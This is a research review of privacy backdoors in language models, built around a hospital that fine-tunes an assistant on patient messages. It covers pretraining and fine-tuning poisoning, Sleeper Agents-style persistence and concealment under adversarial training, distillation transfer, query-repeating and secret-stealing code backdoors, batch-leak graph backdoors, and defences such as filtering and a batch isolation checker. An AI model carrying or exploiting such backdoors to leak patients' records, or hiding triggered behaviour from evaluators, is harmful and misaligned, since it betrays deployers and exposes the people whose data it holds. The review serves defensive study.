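It is less clear whether a backdoor that picks out private records would survive as well. The command was the same every time, but a patient's record is different in every conversation. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as long. The context-extraction test is partial evidence that they would, since its output also changed with every prompt and the behaviour survived. But copying whatever is in the context is a simple rule. Searching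 a database for one person's diagnosis and sending it to an outside address takes several steps, and none of these pretraining experiments tested a task like that.

### When clean training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors in that study survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it hid the behaviour better and looked safer than it was. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining.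 An outsider who can only post web text doesn't have that access.

Other backdoors have disappeared easily. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate rose above 90%, but clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same public collection, but training on it had almost no effect on their backdoor.

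The gap may come from what each backdoor made the model do. The first made it comply with harmful requests, which safety preference training penalises. The second made it download programs, which the training didn't cover. The same explanation fits the harmful-request backdoor that failed to survive in the 2024 pretraining experiments, although *Sleeper Agents* shows that training against a behaviour doesn't always remove it. If this explanation is right, a disclosure backdoor could be hard to remove with training that doesn't target it. A hospital assistant often should repeat a patient's details, so general safety training is unlikely to discourage it.

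Deliberate removal has had mixed results too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 115 experiments in which defenders trained a known, harmless backdoor into an agent to try to displace an unknown one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the agent to forget the harmless backdoor then removed almost all the rest.

### Distillation

Developers make many smaller commercial models by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Whether the student inherits a backdoor from the teacher depends largely on which outputs it learns from. Some developers use only the text that the teacher writes. Others train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text alone.

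*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared training student models on a teacher's text with training them to match the teacher's probabilities. The teachers refused to answer whenever a trigger was present, but the students never saw an example of the backdoor. Students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.1% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 0.75% for models that had no contact with the teacher. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. These results are for the most successful of four triggers.

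Text alone carried so little of the backdoor because the teacher's answers contain almost no trace of it when the trigger is absent. Even then, the teacher's probabilities can lean slightly towards the hidden behaviour. But De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that matching probabilities isn't always enough to transfer a backdoor. They distilled teachers carrying six existing types of backdoor, and no student's attack success rate reached 6%, because the triggers hardly ever occurred in the training prompts.

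De Muri and colleagues then designed backdoors to survive distillation, assuming an attacker who can guess roughly what data the student's developer will use. These worked about 60% of the time in some students, but some of the success rates are misleading. One student based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, gave harmful answers to 63.3% of triggered requests but also to 45.3% of requests without the trigger. Distillation had damaged its safety training in general, and its developer would soon have noticed. A backdoor that made the model answer in French was much more specific to the trigger after distillation, working on about 50% to 69% of triggered prompts and appearing in at most 3.3% of the others.

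For the hospital, a student model trained only on a suspect model's text looks much safer than a copy of the suspect model, if that text contains no triggered replies. A small model deserves more suspicion if its developer also had the suspect model's output probabilities. Neither team tested a backdoor that discloses data.

### From small test models to commercial ones

All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, because pretraining is expensive. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the agent experiment had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for context extraction. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Their concern is reasonable, but it extrapolates from three model sizes to models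 many times larger, and their middle model's results with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs.

A backdoor's failure in a small model is also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their harmful-request backdoor may have failed because the models were too weak to answer such requests coherently. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text. A more capable model might have learned the behaviour properly.

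Commercial training also includes steps that the experiments left out. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody knows whether it would weaken a backdoor. Post-training at a large provider is much longer than a few hundred practice tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose that providers measure the combined effect by putting harmless backdoors into their own full-size training runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which ones still work in the finished model.

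## Recovering a deployer's fine-tuning records

The backdoors in the pretraining experiments either copied text from the context or wrote a fixed command. Recovering the hospital's 5,000 patient messages is harder because they aren't in the context, and the supplier of the base model hadn't seen them when it built the backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* shows that a tampered base model can still disclose such data. In some of its tests, the model reproduced most of the deployer's queries word for word.

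### A base model that repeats its training queries

A fine-tuning example for an assistant usually consists of a user's query and the response the model should give. At the hospital, these are the patient's message and the clinic's reply. The researchers set out to recover the queries because they are hard to reconstruct from anything else, whereas anyone who has a query can get a decent response by giving it to a capable model. The patients' messages also contain most of the symptoms, names and worries.

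Acting as the supplier, the team first trained each model on 5,000 public examples and taught it to repeat queries from them whenever it received a particular trigger instruction. Acting as the deployer, they then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 different examples, none of them poisoned. When they gave the fine-tuned model the trigger, it repeated queries from the deployer's data. The supplier's and deployer's queries hardly overlapped (0% for one deployer dataset and 0.28% for the other), so the model can't have learned the answers from the supplier.

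The backdoor works because the model learns a general rule rather than a list of queries. A chat model trained on whole conversations learns to predict both users' messages and its own replies, but an outsider normally sees only the replies. The backdoor links the two, so the model's reply after the trigger resembles a user's message from training. Fine-tuning on new queries changes the user messages the model predicts, and therefore also changes its output after the trigger. The team checked this by comparing the words the model was likely to produce after one common opening with the words it had learned to predict from users. The difference between the two distributions, on a scale where 0 means identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

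The attack depends on a setting that many developers never look at. Fine-tuning software can train the model to predict either the whole example or only the response. With the whole example, the model also learns to predict the patient's message and may memorise it. Several open-source tools used the whole example by default, including the version of Hugging Face's popular TRL library that the team used. Training the model to predict only the responses made extraction infeasible in the team's test.

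The experiments covered two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. One deployer dataset held general instructions, and the other added questions about finance. The attacker could ask for queries that began with a chosen word, so its success depended partly on knowing which words users tend to begin with. In the practical setting, the attacker knew nothing about the deployer's data and took common opening words from public datasets. It recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries exactly. In the ideal setting, it knew every opening word and how many queries began with each, and it recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

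Ordinary fine-tuning alone would have leaked some of the queries, but the backdoor increased the leak. In a smaller test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the team gave the same instruction to a version that had never learned to obey it. That version reproduced 9.1% of the queries, compared with 39.6% for the backdoored one.

The backdoor didn't make the models worse at their ordinary work. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, both with and without it. The attack itself is easier to notice, because the practical tests drew 2,000 replies for each opening word, or about 100,000 for 50 words. A hospital that reviewed its assistant's logs would have a fair chance of spotting so many similar requests.

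### Measuring a partial match

Many replies get part of a query right and then go wrong. To score them, the researchers used a match ratio, which finds the training query that shares the longest opening with the reply and then calculates:

match ratio = 2 × length of the shared opening ÷ (length of the query + length of the reply)

Suppose a patient wrote "Can I take ibuprofen with my new blood pressure tablets?" and the model produces "Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin?" If we count words instead of tokens, the query has 10, the model's output has 7, and they share the first 6. The match ratio is 2 × 6 ÷ (10 + 7), or about 0.71. An exact copy scores 1.

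The table gives match ratios, as percentages, for the general-instruction dataset. The attacker knew the true opening words and sampled ten replies for each opening. The mean is the average ratio across the ten replies, and the best is the highest.

| Model | Mean, no backdoor | Mean, backdoor | Best of ten, no backdoor | Best of ten, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 49.4 |
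| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 27.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 81.3 |

Within each family, the larger model leaked more. The columns without a backdoor show that a model can score 10% or 20% by starting its reply the way people commonly start questions, so a low match ratio may not mean that the model leaked any records.

The measure can also miss a serious leak. If the model had written "Could I take ibuprofen with my new blood pressure tablets?", the ratio would be 0 because the first word differs, yet the reply would reveal everything the patient asked. A reply with the right opening but the wrong drug scores 0.71, although it would mislead anyone who believed it. For patient records, counting how many names, diagnoses and doses the model reproduced correctly would be more useful.

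An attacker without the original data can't calculate the match ratio and has to guess which replies are real. The researchers suggest that memorised queries are more likely to appear repeatedly, so repetition helps the attacker guess but doesn't prove that a message is real. The attacker would probably end up with a mixture of real and invented patient messages, which would still expose the patients whose messages were real.

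Most errors came near the start of a reply. Once the model had produced several correct words, it tended to get the rest of the query right. Someone who already knows how a patient's message begins would therefore have a considerable advantage in recovering the rest.

### Probing and longer training as defences

A deployer might test for this backdoor by asking the model, in plain language, to repeat its training queries. The researchers tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the trigger was a plain-language instruction, a request worded differently from the trigger recovered 26.7% of the queries from the backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one. A deployer with a clean model for comparison would notice the difference.

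The team then replaced the trigger with a meaningless phrase. The new trigger still recovered 35.9% of the queries, but the plain-language test recovered only 6.2%, close to the result for a clean model. The test therefore detects backdoors with obvious triggers, but a low recovery rate doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

The leak generally worsened as the deployer made more passes through its data, up to ten, although the match ratio rose little after the seventh or eighth. By contrast, the established backdoors that Cui and colleagues studied lost much of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning. Each pass helps the model memorise the private queries, and nothing in the clean data conflicts with the backdoor. Fewer passes should leak less but might make the assistant worse.

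Several other ordinary choices gave little protection. Training only an adapter left the mean match ratio almost unchanged for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and lowered it from 43.3% to 40.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory didn't help either. Adding 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests to the deployer's data raised the share of extraction attempts that the Llama model refused from 1.8% to 11.9%, but the attacker could make up for this by asking more often and discarding the refusals.

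Keeping the base model's name secret would not be enough to protect the hospital's records either. The researchers added a separate backdoor solely to identify models built on theirs. Its trigger produced the expected reply 99% of the time in one fine-tuned model and 81% in another, and never in models without the backdoor. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights, reduced the leak but also greatly reduced accuracy.

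### Earlier attacks through the base model

Researchers had already shown that a base model could be built to reveal the data it was later trained on, but those attacks required more access or more knowledge of the records. In 2024, Feng and Tramèr altered a model's weights directly so that some would store individual training examples. When a simple unit in a network processes an input, training changes the unit's weights in proportion to that input. If only one example activates the unit, the change amounts to a copy of that example.

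Fine-tuning goes on for thousands of steps, and later examples would blur the copy of a captured example. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units, called data traps, that switch off after capturing an example. A trap closes properly if the model misclassifies the captured example, which happens with a probability of about 1 − 1/C when there are C categories, or about 98% with 50 categories.

They recovered dozens of training examples, including nearly perfect copies of questions used to fine-tune BERT, an older language model they had set up to classify text. But this required reading the fine-tuned model's weights. With queries alone, they reconstructed inputs only from a small image classifier. The traps also took up part of the model and reduced its accuracy. This kind of attack would threaten a hospital that published its fine-tuned model for other clinics more than one that offered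 only a chat window.

An attacker who can't reconstruct a record may still be able to confirm that it was in the training data (membership inference). Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, built base models that make this much easier. The attacker starts with a list of candidate records and trains the language model to memorise all of them before releasing it. When the victim fine-tunes the model, candidates in the private data stay well memorised, while the model starts to forget the others. The attacker then compares how well the fine-tuned model predicts each candidate.

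In one test, they fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, on a large collection of hospital notes to which they had added invented patients with rare diseases. They set the attack to wrongly flag 1% of the records that weren't in the training data. It then identified 2.4% of the records that were in the training data when the base model was ordinary, and 93.3% when it was poisoned.

Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 people, 50 of whom are in a hospital's training data. With the poisoned model, the attacker would flag about 47 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950, so about 83% of the people flagged would be in the data. With the ordinary model, the attacker would flag about one of the 50 and again about 10 of the others, so most of the people flagged would not be in the data.

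The attack was tested on invented targets, whose regular format probably made them easy to memorise. It also required the probabilities that the model assigned to words, which a chat window usually hides. In a separate test with a general language model and more varied personal data, poisoning raised correct identifications from 4.9% to 87.4%, but only to 44.8% when the service revealed just the five most likely words. The attacker didn't need an exact list of targets, since the rate still reached 66.4% for records of the same kind that it hadn't targeted.

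In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the rest of a fine-tuning record from its opening. The attacker first trains the base model to do badly on false versions of the record. The model then overfits to the true version during fine-tuning, learning its text too closely. They tested 500 records of each type, giving the attacker the first 20% of each. For Llama 2, the attack raised the number recovered from 93 to 177 for news summaries and from 8 to 32 for records containing personal information.

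Knowing more of each record helped considerably. An attacker who knew half of each news summary recovered the rest of 326 out of 500. Training only an adapter reduced the leak much more than it did in the query-repeating attack. The attacker recovered 18 news summaries and 5 personal records from the poisoned Llama 2 model. The results of Wen's team also didn't carry over well to the news data, where Rashid and colleagues found that a simulated version of that attack identified training records about as well as an ordinary model did.

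More recently, Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, reported much higher recovery of particular secrets. They recovered 0% to 15% of the target secrets without an attack, and at least 99% in every model they tested when the base model was poisoned. But their attacker knows the text that comes before each secret. That may be realistic for a standard form on which only a patient's number changes, but much less so for a free-text message. According to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, guessing the preceding text is largely ineffective for secrets such as access keys, but attackers who can tamper with a model's code have another way to find them.

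The query-repeating backdoor needs less than any of these. The attacker doesn't need to read the weights, hold candidate records or know how a particular record begins.

### An honest base model and a malicious contributor

Even if the base model has no backdoor, someone may poison the hospital's fine-tuning data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this with datasets that many people contribute to. Their attacker submits a few examples, waits for the deployer to train on them, and then queries the finished model to recover other people's contributions. The attacker knows the subject of the dataset but not which base model the deployer uses.

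The poisoned examples teach the model to respond to requests about a topic with questions like those in its training data, including questions contributed by people other than the attacker. As in the base-model attack, the attacker plants a general behaviour that exposes private content the model learns from the deployer's own training.

Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models on about 5,000 maths problems, and repeated the experiment with a mixture of maths and coding problems. They counted a problem as recovered if the model reproduced it almost word for word. After ordinary fine-tuning on the maths data, 2.38% of the problems (roughly 120) could be recovered from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding 50 poisoned examples, about 1% of the training data, raised this to 8.84% (445).

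The effect of poisoning varied a good deal. On the mixed dataset, 50 poisoned examples raised recovery from 1.90% to 5.85% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 1.19% to 0.84% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 100 poisoned examples in the data, recovery from the smaller Qwen model on the maths problems rose from 6.48% to 19.31% when Furukawa and Oprea allowed the attacker ten times as many replies.

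A larger dataset gave no protection. With 100 poisoned examples in each case, the smaller Qwen model leaked 6.79% of 2,500 maths problems (about 170) and 7.51% of 10,000 (about 750). This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

Some contributors control only the query in a training example. When a company trains on conversations with its own chatbot, for instance, a user writes the query and the chatbot writes the response. Furukawa and Oprea also tested this case, and 100 poisoned examples raised recovery from the larger Qwen model to 3.49%, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both halves. The hospital's dataset has a similar weakness, because anyone who can message a clinic as a patient can write a query that may end up in it. However, clinic staff write the replies, and the experiments didn't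 cover staff-written replies to an attacker's queries.

### Filtering out the poisoned examples

The obvious defence is to screen contributions before training. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three programs that look for unusual text, along with a language model that judged whether each example was suitable. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags:

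F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0, for a filter that finds nothing, to 1, for a perfect filter. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't score well by flagging everything. The best filter had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. It missed about 61 of every 100 poisoned examples, and nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. The language-model judge scored 0.024, and most of the other configurations found no poisoned examples.

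Since 50 poisoned examples were enough for the 8.84% result, the 61 that got past the best filter might do just as much damage. The filters failed because each poisoned example is a sensible question on the right subject, and a reviewer at the hospital would have the same difficulty. Checking who submitted the examples, and whether one person submitted many similar ones, may work better than reading them one at a time, although the study didn't test that.

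### Earlier attacks through contributed data

The idea that a contributor could expose other people's data goes back to *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly treated poisoning as a way to make a model behave badly and extraction as a separate threat to privacy. Tramèr and colleagues compared combining the two to older attacks in computer security, in which an attacker who can change a message can use that ability to read it.

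In one experiment, researchers hid a six-digit number in Wikipedia text and trained a language model on it. An attacker who ranked all possible numbers by the probability the model assigned them needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the right one. When the attacker had added 64 poisoned sentences to the training data, the median fell to 230, which would still be too many for a system that locks an account after a few wrong attempts.

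To find out whether the victim's data contains a suspected record, an attacker needs poisoned data that makes the victim's copy change the model's behaviour as much as possible. If the attacker simply added many copies of the record, the model would memorise it whether or not the victim's data contained it, and the attacker would learn nothing.

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires less prior knowledge than earlier attacks. The attacker needs only a vague idea of how the users' data is structured and inserts as few as tens of harmless-looking sentences into the training data. The attack extracted personal information such as credit card numbers with success rates above 10%, and sometimes as high as 50%. According to Furukawa and Oprea, poison inserted during pretraining can increase leakage of personal information that first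 appears in the fine-tuning data. In principle, someone who can only post text on the web might therefore weaken the privacy of a dataset that doesn't exist yet.

Both attacks look for a particular kind of secret, such as a number in a known context. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker instead collects whatever questions the model reveals. This attacker recovers a smaller share of the data but doesn't need to know what any record looks like.

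### Comparing the two routes

The headline recovery rates are 76.3% for a malicious supplier, who controls the whole base model, and 8.84% for a malicious contributor, who may control only 50 examples. These figures may exaggerate the supplier's advantage, because the supplier's attack did much worse when Furukawa and Oprea reran it under their own conditions than it had in the original study. The table shows the percentage of training queries that each method recovered almost word for word, with 100 poisoned examples for the contributor.

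| Data and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Malicious supplier | Malicious contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.84 | 3.89 | 6.48 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Maths, Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.85 | 2.22 | 4.47 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 14B | 2.38 | 2.30 | 8.44 |
| Finance, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.22 | 1.04 | 1.84 |
| Finance, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.16 | 2.34 | 3.69 |
| Finance, Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.06 | 5.74 | 6.65 |
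| Finance, Qwen2.5 14B | 2.04 | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The finance rows use the same public collection as the original study, so the kind of data can't fully explain the lower recovery. Scoring can't explain it either, because Furukawa and Oprea accepted near matches, while the original team counted only exact ones. Furukawa and Oprea's deployer made three passes through the data instead of five, which would reduce memorisation. They also drew fewer replies than the original practical tests, about 20,000 for the finance data. But the original team recovered 39.6% of the general instructions from the smaller Qwen model with only 15,000 replies.

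Another possible reason is that Furukawa and Oprea began with models that their developers had already trained as assistants, while the original team mostly began with the raw pretrained versions. Neither study isolates the cause. A supplier can achieve the 76.3% figure under favourable conditions, but the rerun suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect to lose that much.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that the backdoor worked on 5,000 competition maths problems, but the results it gives for two models are identical, to the last decimal, to those for the same models on the finance data. This looks like a copying error, so the rerun is better evidence of how the attack performs on maths problems. In the rerun, the supplier sometimes did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

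The two routes call for different precautions. The supplier has to get its model adopted, so obtaining the base model from a trusted developer removes most of that risk. A contributor can succeed with any base model but has to get examples into the dataset, which is easy with public collections and harder if the hospital uses only its own records. Both attackers must query the finished assistant many times, and both benefit when the deployer trains on the query text. In most of Furukawa and Oprea's tests, however, poisoning still increased the leak slightly when the deployer trained only on responses.

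### From maths problems to patient messages

The datasets in the two main studies contain maths problems, coding exercises, general instructions and questions about money, but no patient messages. Medical correspondence differs from this material in ways that affect the results in both directions.

A model can easily reproduce short, common questions without having memorised them. The finance queries averaged 12 tokens, compared with 64 for the maths problems and 170 for the mixture of maths and coding. Furukawa and Oprea found that models already wrote text resembling the finance queries before being fine-tuned on them, possibly because such questions are easy to invent or because the models had seen similar ones in earlier training. Some of the apparent recovery from general instructions may therefore be guessing. A patient's message about a rare side effect, with a date and a doctor's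 name, is much harder to guess, so an exact copy would be strong evidence of a leak.

Longer and more individual messages are probably also harder to recover in full. *Forget to Flourish* recovered far fewer personal records than news summaries from Llama 2, with or without the attack. But after poisoning the smaller model, GPT-Neo, it recovered 103 of 500 personal records, not far below the 120 news summaries. The researchers also found that duplicates in the training data sharply increased recovery, especially of personal information. A patient who writes to the clinic every month about the same condition could therefore be more exposed than one who writes once.

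The counts also don't measure harm. A maths problem with one number changed is still nearly the same problem, and Furukawa and Oprea's looser measure, which compares meaning, accepts different numbers. In a patient's message, a changed dose or date could make the information false. But an attacker needs only a name and a diagnosis to do damage. If 2% of the hospital's messages leaked, that would be 100 messages, some of them from people whom the exposure could seriously harm.

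The available medical evidence points to a real risk. The Yale records showed that models can memorise health information without any backdoor, and the clinical test by Wen and colleagues showed that a poisoned base model can make patients in the training data much easier to identify. The hospital could get a better estimate of its own risk by adding invented patients to a copy of its dataset, fine-tuning the model it plans to use on that copy, and counting how many of the invented details it can extract from the model. This test would measure ordinary memorisation, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the hospital happened to use the trigger.

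## Backdoors in a model's code and architecture

So far, the attacks on fine-tuning records have mostly hidden the backdoor in weights or training examples. A model downloaded from a public library often includes other parts that an attacker can use without poisoning any data. Weights are only numbers, so the computer also needs instructions for which calculations to do with them and in what order. The supplier may provide these instructions as code, usually in Python, or as a computation graph, a file that lists every operation and where its result goes next.

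A filter that searches training data for poisoned examples can't find a backdoor in the code or the graph, because the data may contain no such examples. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced backdoors that hide in a model's architecture. According to *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), such backdoors can survive even if the owner resets all the weights and retrains the model. The hospital's fine-tuning changes the model far less than this retraining would.

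Suppliers include code because new designs often need calculations that standard software doesn't yet support. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. But nearly half of the site's top 60 text-generation models needed it, according to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. Once a user agrees to run the code, it has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

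### Stealing secrets from a model trained offline

Hostile code can steal secrets from the patients' messages even if the hospital fine-tunes its model on a computer with no internet connection. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning*, by researchers at Nanjing University, presents code that makes the model memorise the secrets. The attacker can collect them once the hospital connects the finished model to users.

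The code looks for typical patterns, such as the format of a phone number, in the tokens that pass through the model. When it finds a match, it assigns that secret a number and trains the model to output the secret when a query contains that number. It repeats this training several times, because a model would otherwise soon forget a random string seen only once. After deployment, the attacker queries the model with each number in order. Each reply includes a short check code, calculated partly from the secret, which lets the attacker detect secrets that the model has made up.

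The team tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using invented secrets that made up about 0.37% of the training text, the natural share of private data in a collection of real business emails. The attacker recovered exactly all of the roughly 400 secrets in the patients' questions from 12,000 medical conversations, 99.1% of those in the emails, and 98.4% of those in a set of programming tasks. The models did at most 3% worse at their ordinary work. The query-repeating method from *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* recovered none of the secrets from the same data, because nothing in the surrounding text helps a model predict a random string.

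The attacker would also need fewer than 900 queries to collect about 850 secrets, whereas the query-repeating attack drew roughly 100,000 replies in its practical tests. The hospital would probably not notice so few queries, but it might notice that they all had the same structure.

A model can hold only a limited number of secrets this way. The attacker recovered 66.9% of the secrets from the 3-billion-parameter model when they made up 0.68% of the medical text, but only 17.1% when they made up 0.82%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the recovery rates were 84.8% and 46.8%. These tests used planted secrets, but the team separately checked whether the code could find real ones. It located 98.9% of the sensitive items in 18,302 emails that the team hadn't used to design the search rules. None of those items was a social security number, so the evidence for identity numbers comes only from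 invented ones.

The researchers also tried several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Four programs that scan code or model files for known dangers | No alerts |
| 30 code reviews by AI models | None identified the theft |
| A safety filter on the model's replies | Let through 23% of replies with plainly written secrets and 94% once the code disguised them |
| A filter that removes odd words from queries | The attacker still recovered 99.9% |
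| An automated search for the trigger | Found no working trigger |
| Differential privacy during training | The attacker recovered nothing, but the model lost over half of what it gained from fine-tuning |

The AI reviews were a weaker test than they sound. The researchers asked for a general safety review and deliberately didn't mention backdoors, as an unsuspecting customer wouldn't. In the one review the paper prints, the AI model rated the unusual handling of training updates as a high risk to data integrity but attributed it to bad engineering. A human reviewer who followed up that warning might have found the attack. Differential privacy worked in the test, but the researchers point out that hostile code could detect it and switch it off.

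The hospital might notice that training takes longer (by 13.8% in the team's measurements), but only if it has a clean run to compare. The software doesn't report a jump in error during training, the usual sign of trouble, because the code keeps its own contribution out of the reported figure. The researchers suggest monitoring how much each layer of the model changes at each step, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

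Hostile code can also enter through the software that runs the training. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious add-on of the kind developers install to speed up training. It copied the training settings, such as how quickly the model learns, into the finished model's weights or replies, and an outsider recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset. These settings are trade secrets rather than personal records. But like the Nanjing attack, the add-on sent the data out through the model itself, so blocking network connections wouldn't have stopped it. It could also strengthen somebody else's poisoning, so that a single poisoned image planted a backdoor in an image classifier more than 97% of the time.

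Hospitals can train a model together through federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that this protects patients only if the training code is not malicious. They consider a compromised central server that sends all participants code that makes the model memorise their data.

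### How one user's request can leak to another

Backdoored code and graphs can also expose data after training, when the server combines patients' requests into batches and applies each operation to a whole batch. Each request has its own position in the batch, and in a correctly built model no data moves between positions.

Küchler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed an architectural backdoor that breaks this rule by adding a few operations. These operations check whether the attacker's request contains the trigger and, if it does, copy the result from another user's position into the attacker's. The victim still gets a normal reply. The attacker can also replace the victim's reply with one of their choosing. Both versions work whenever the trigger is present and the victim is in the expected position, because the model doesn't have to learn anything.

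Copying a reply doesn't directly reveal the user's question. To reveal it, the backdoor has to get the model to repeat the user's input, which is less certain to work. In tests on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the best versions of the backdoor did this for 93%, 100% and 99% of 100 inputs. The unaltered models repeated the input in 5% to 8% of cases.

An attacker can't normally choose who else is in the batch, so this is a poor way to get a particular patient's records. It would suit someone willing to read any patient's data. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines and only its patients use it, the attacker would have to be a patient or have a patient's login.

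Finding the backdoor by reading the graph would be very difficult, because the copying attacks added only 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Küchler and colleagues think that code review at the leading AI companies may deter employees from planting a backdoor. They are more concerned about third parties who convert a well-known model to another file format and publish the copy. ONNX, a common format, stores a model as a graph. *ShadowLogic* (2025) notes that the documentation for the main software that runs ONNX files describes no built-in way to check whether someone has altered the graph.

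A graph backdoor can also disclose data without a batch. *Agentic ShadowLogic*, from the security company HiddenLayer, describes one that intercepts web addresses as a model writes instructions for its tools. If the backdoor changed the address to which the hospital's agent was sending patient data, the data would go to the wrong place even though the model's original address was correct.

### Proving that requests stay separate

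Ordinary testing would miss the batch backdoor, so Küchler and colleagues wrote a program, the Batch Isolation Checker, that examines every path data could take through the graph. It can detect the backdoor without finding the trigger, because any path that could carry data between users is a fault, even if nothing has activated it.

The checker numbers the users in a batch and labels every value in the calculation with the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. A value from user 3 starts with the label (3, 3). When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums:

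(a, b) combined with (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

If user 3's value is added to user 7's, the label becomes (3, 7), and the two different numbers show that data has mixed. Weights belong to no user, so their label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. Later operations can't hide the mixing, because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise. If every part of user 3's output has the label (3, 3) at the end, no other user's input can have affected it.

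Keeping two numbers instead of a full list of users makes the check practical for large models. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check on a 32-processor server, and a deployer needs to run the check only once for each version it uses.

The team ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were safe, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the other 1,050. The checker can't analyse every file because it needs the size of every input, the part of each input that separates the users, and a rule for every operation in the graph.

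The 269 accidental leaks came from a rounding method called dynamic quantization. In these models, the software set the rounding scale from the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch. If one patient's request produces an unusually large number, the rounding becomes coarser for everybody else, and their results change slightly. The researchers say this may be hard to exploit, and they don't report recovering anyone's text from it. Even without an attacker, 43% of the files that received a verdict failed.

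The proof covers only the input sizes the team checked. A backdoor could work at one size and not at others, so the hospital would have to check every version it runs. The proof also assumes that the server and the software that prepares the graph can be trusted, and it doesn't cover clues such as how long a reply takes. It rules out leaks between users in a batch but not other backdoors, so a model that had memorised the hospital's access keys could pass.

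### BadEngram and hidden model components

Some new models include a large table of learned values that resembles a database but is part of the model's weights. The model looks up entries in the table using the last few tokens it has read, and a "gate" sets how strongly each entry affects the calculation. The table is separate from the hospital's retrieval database and from an agent's memory of its users.

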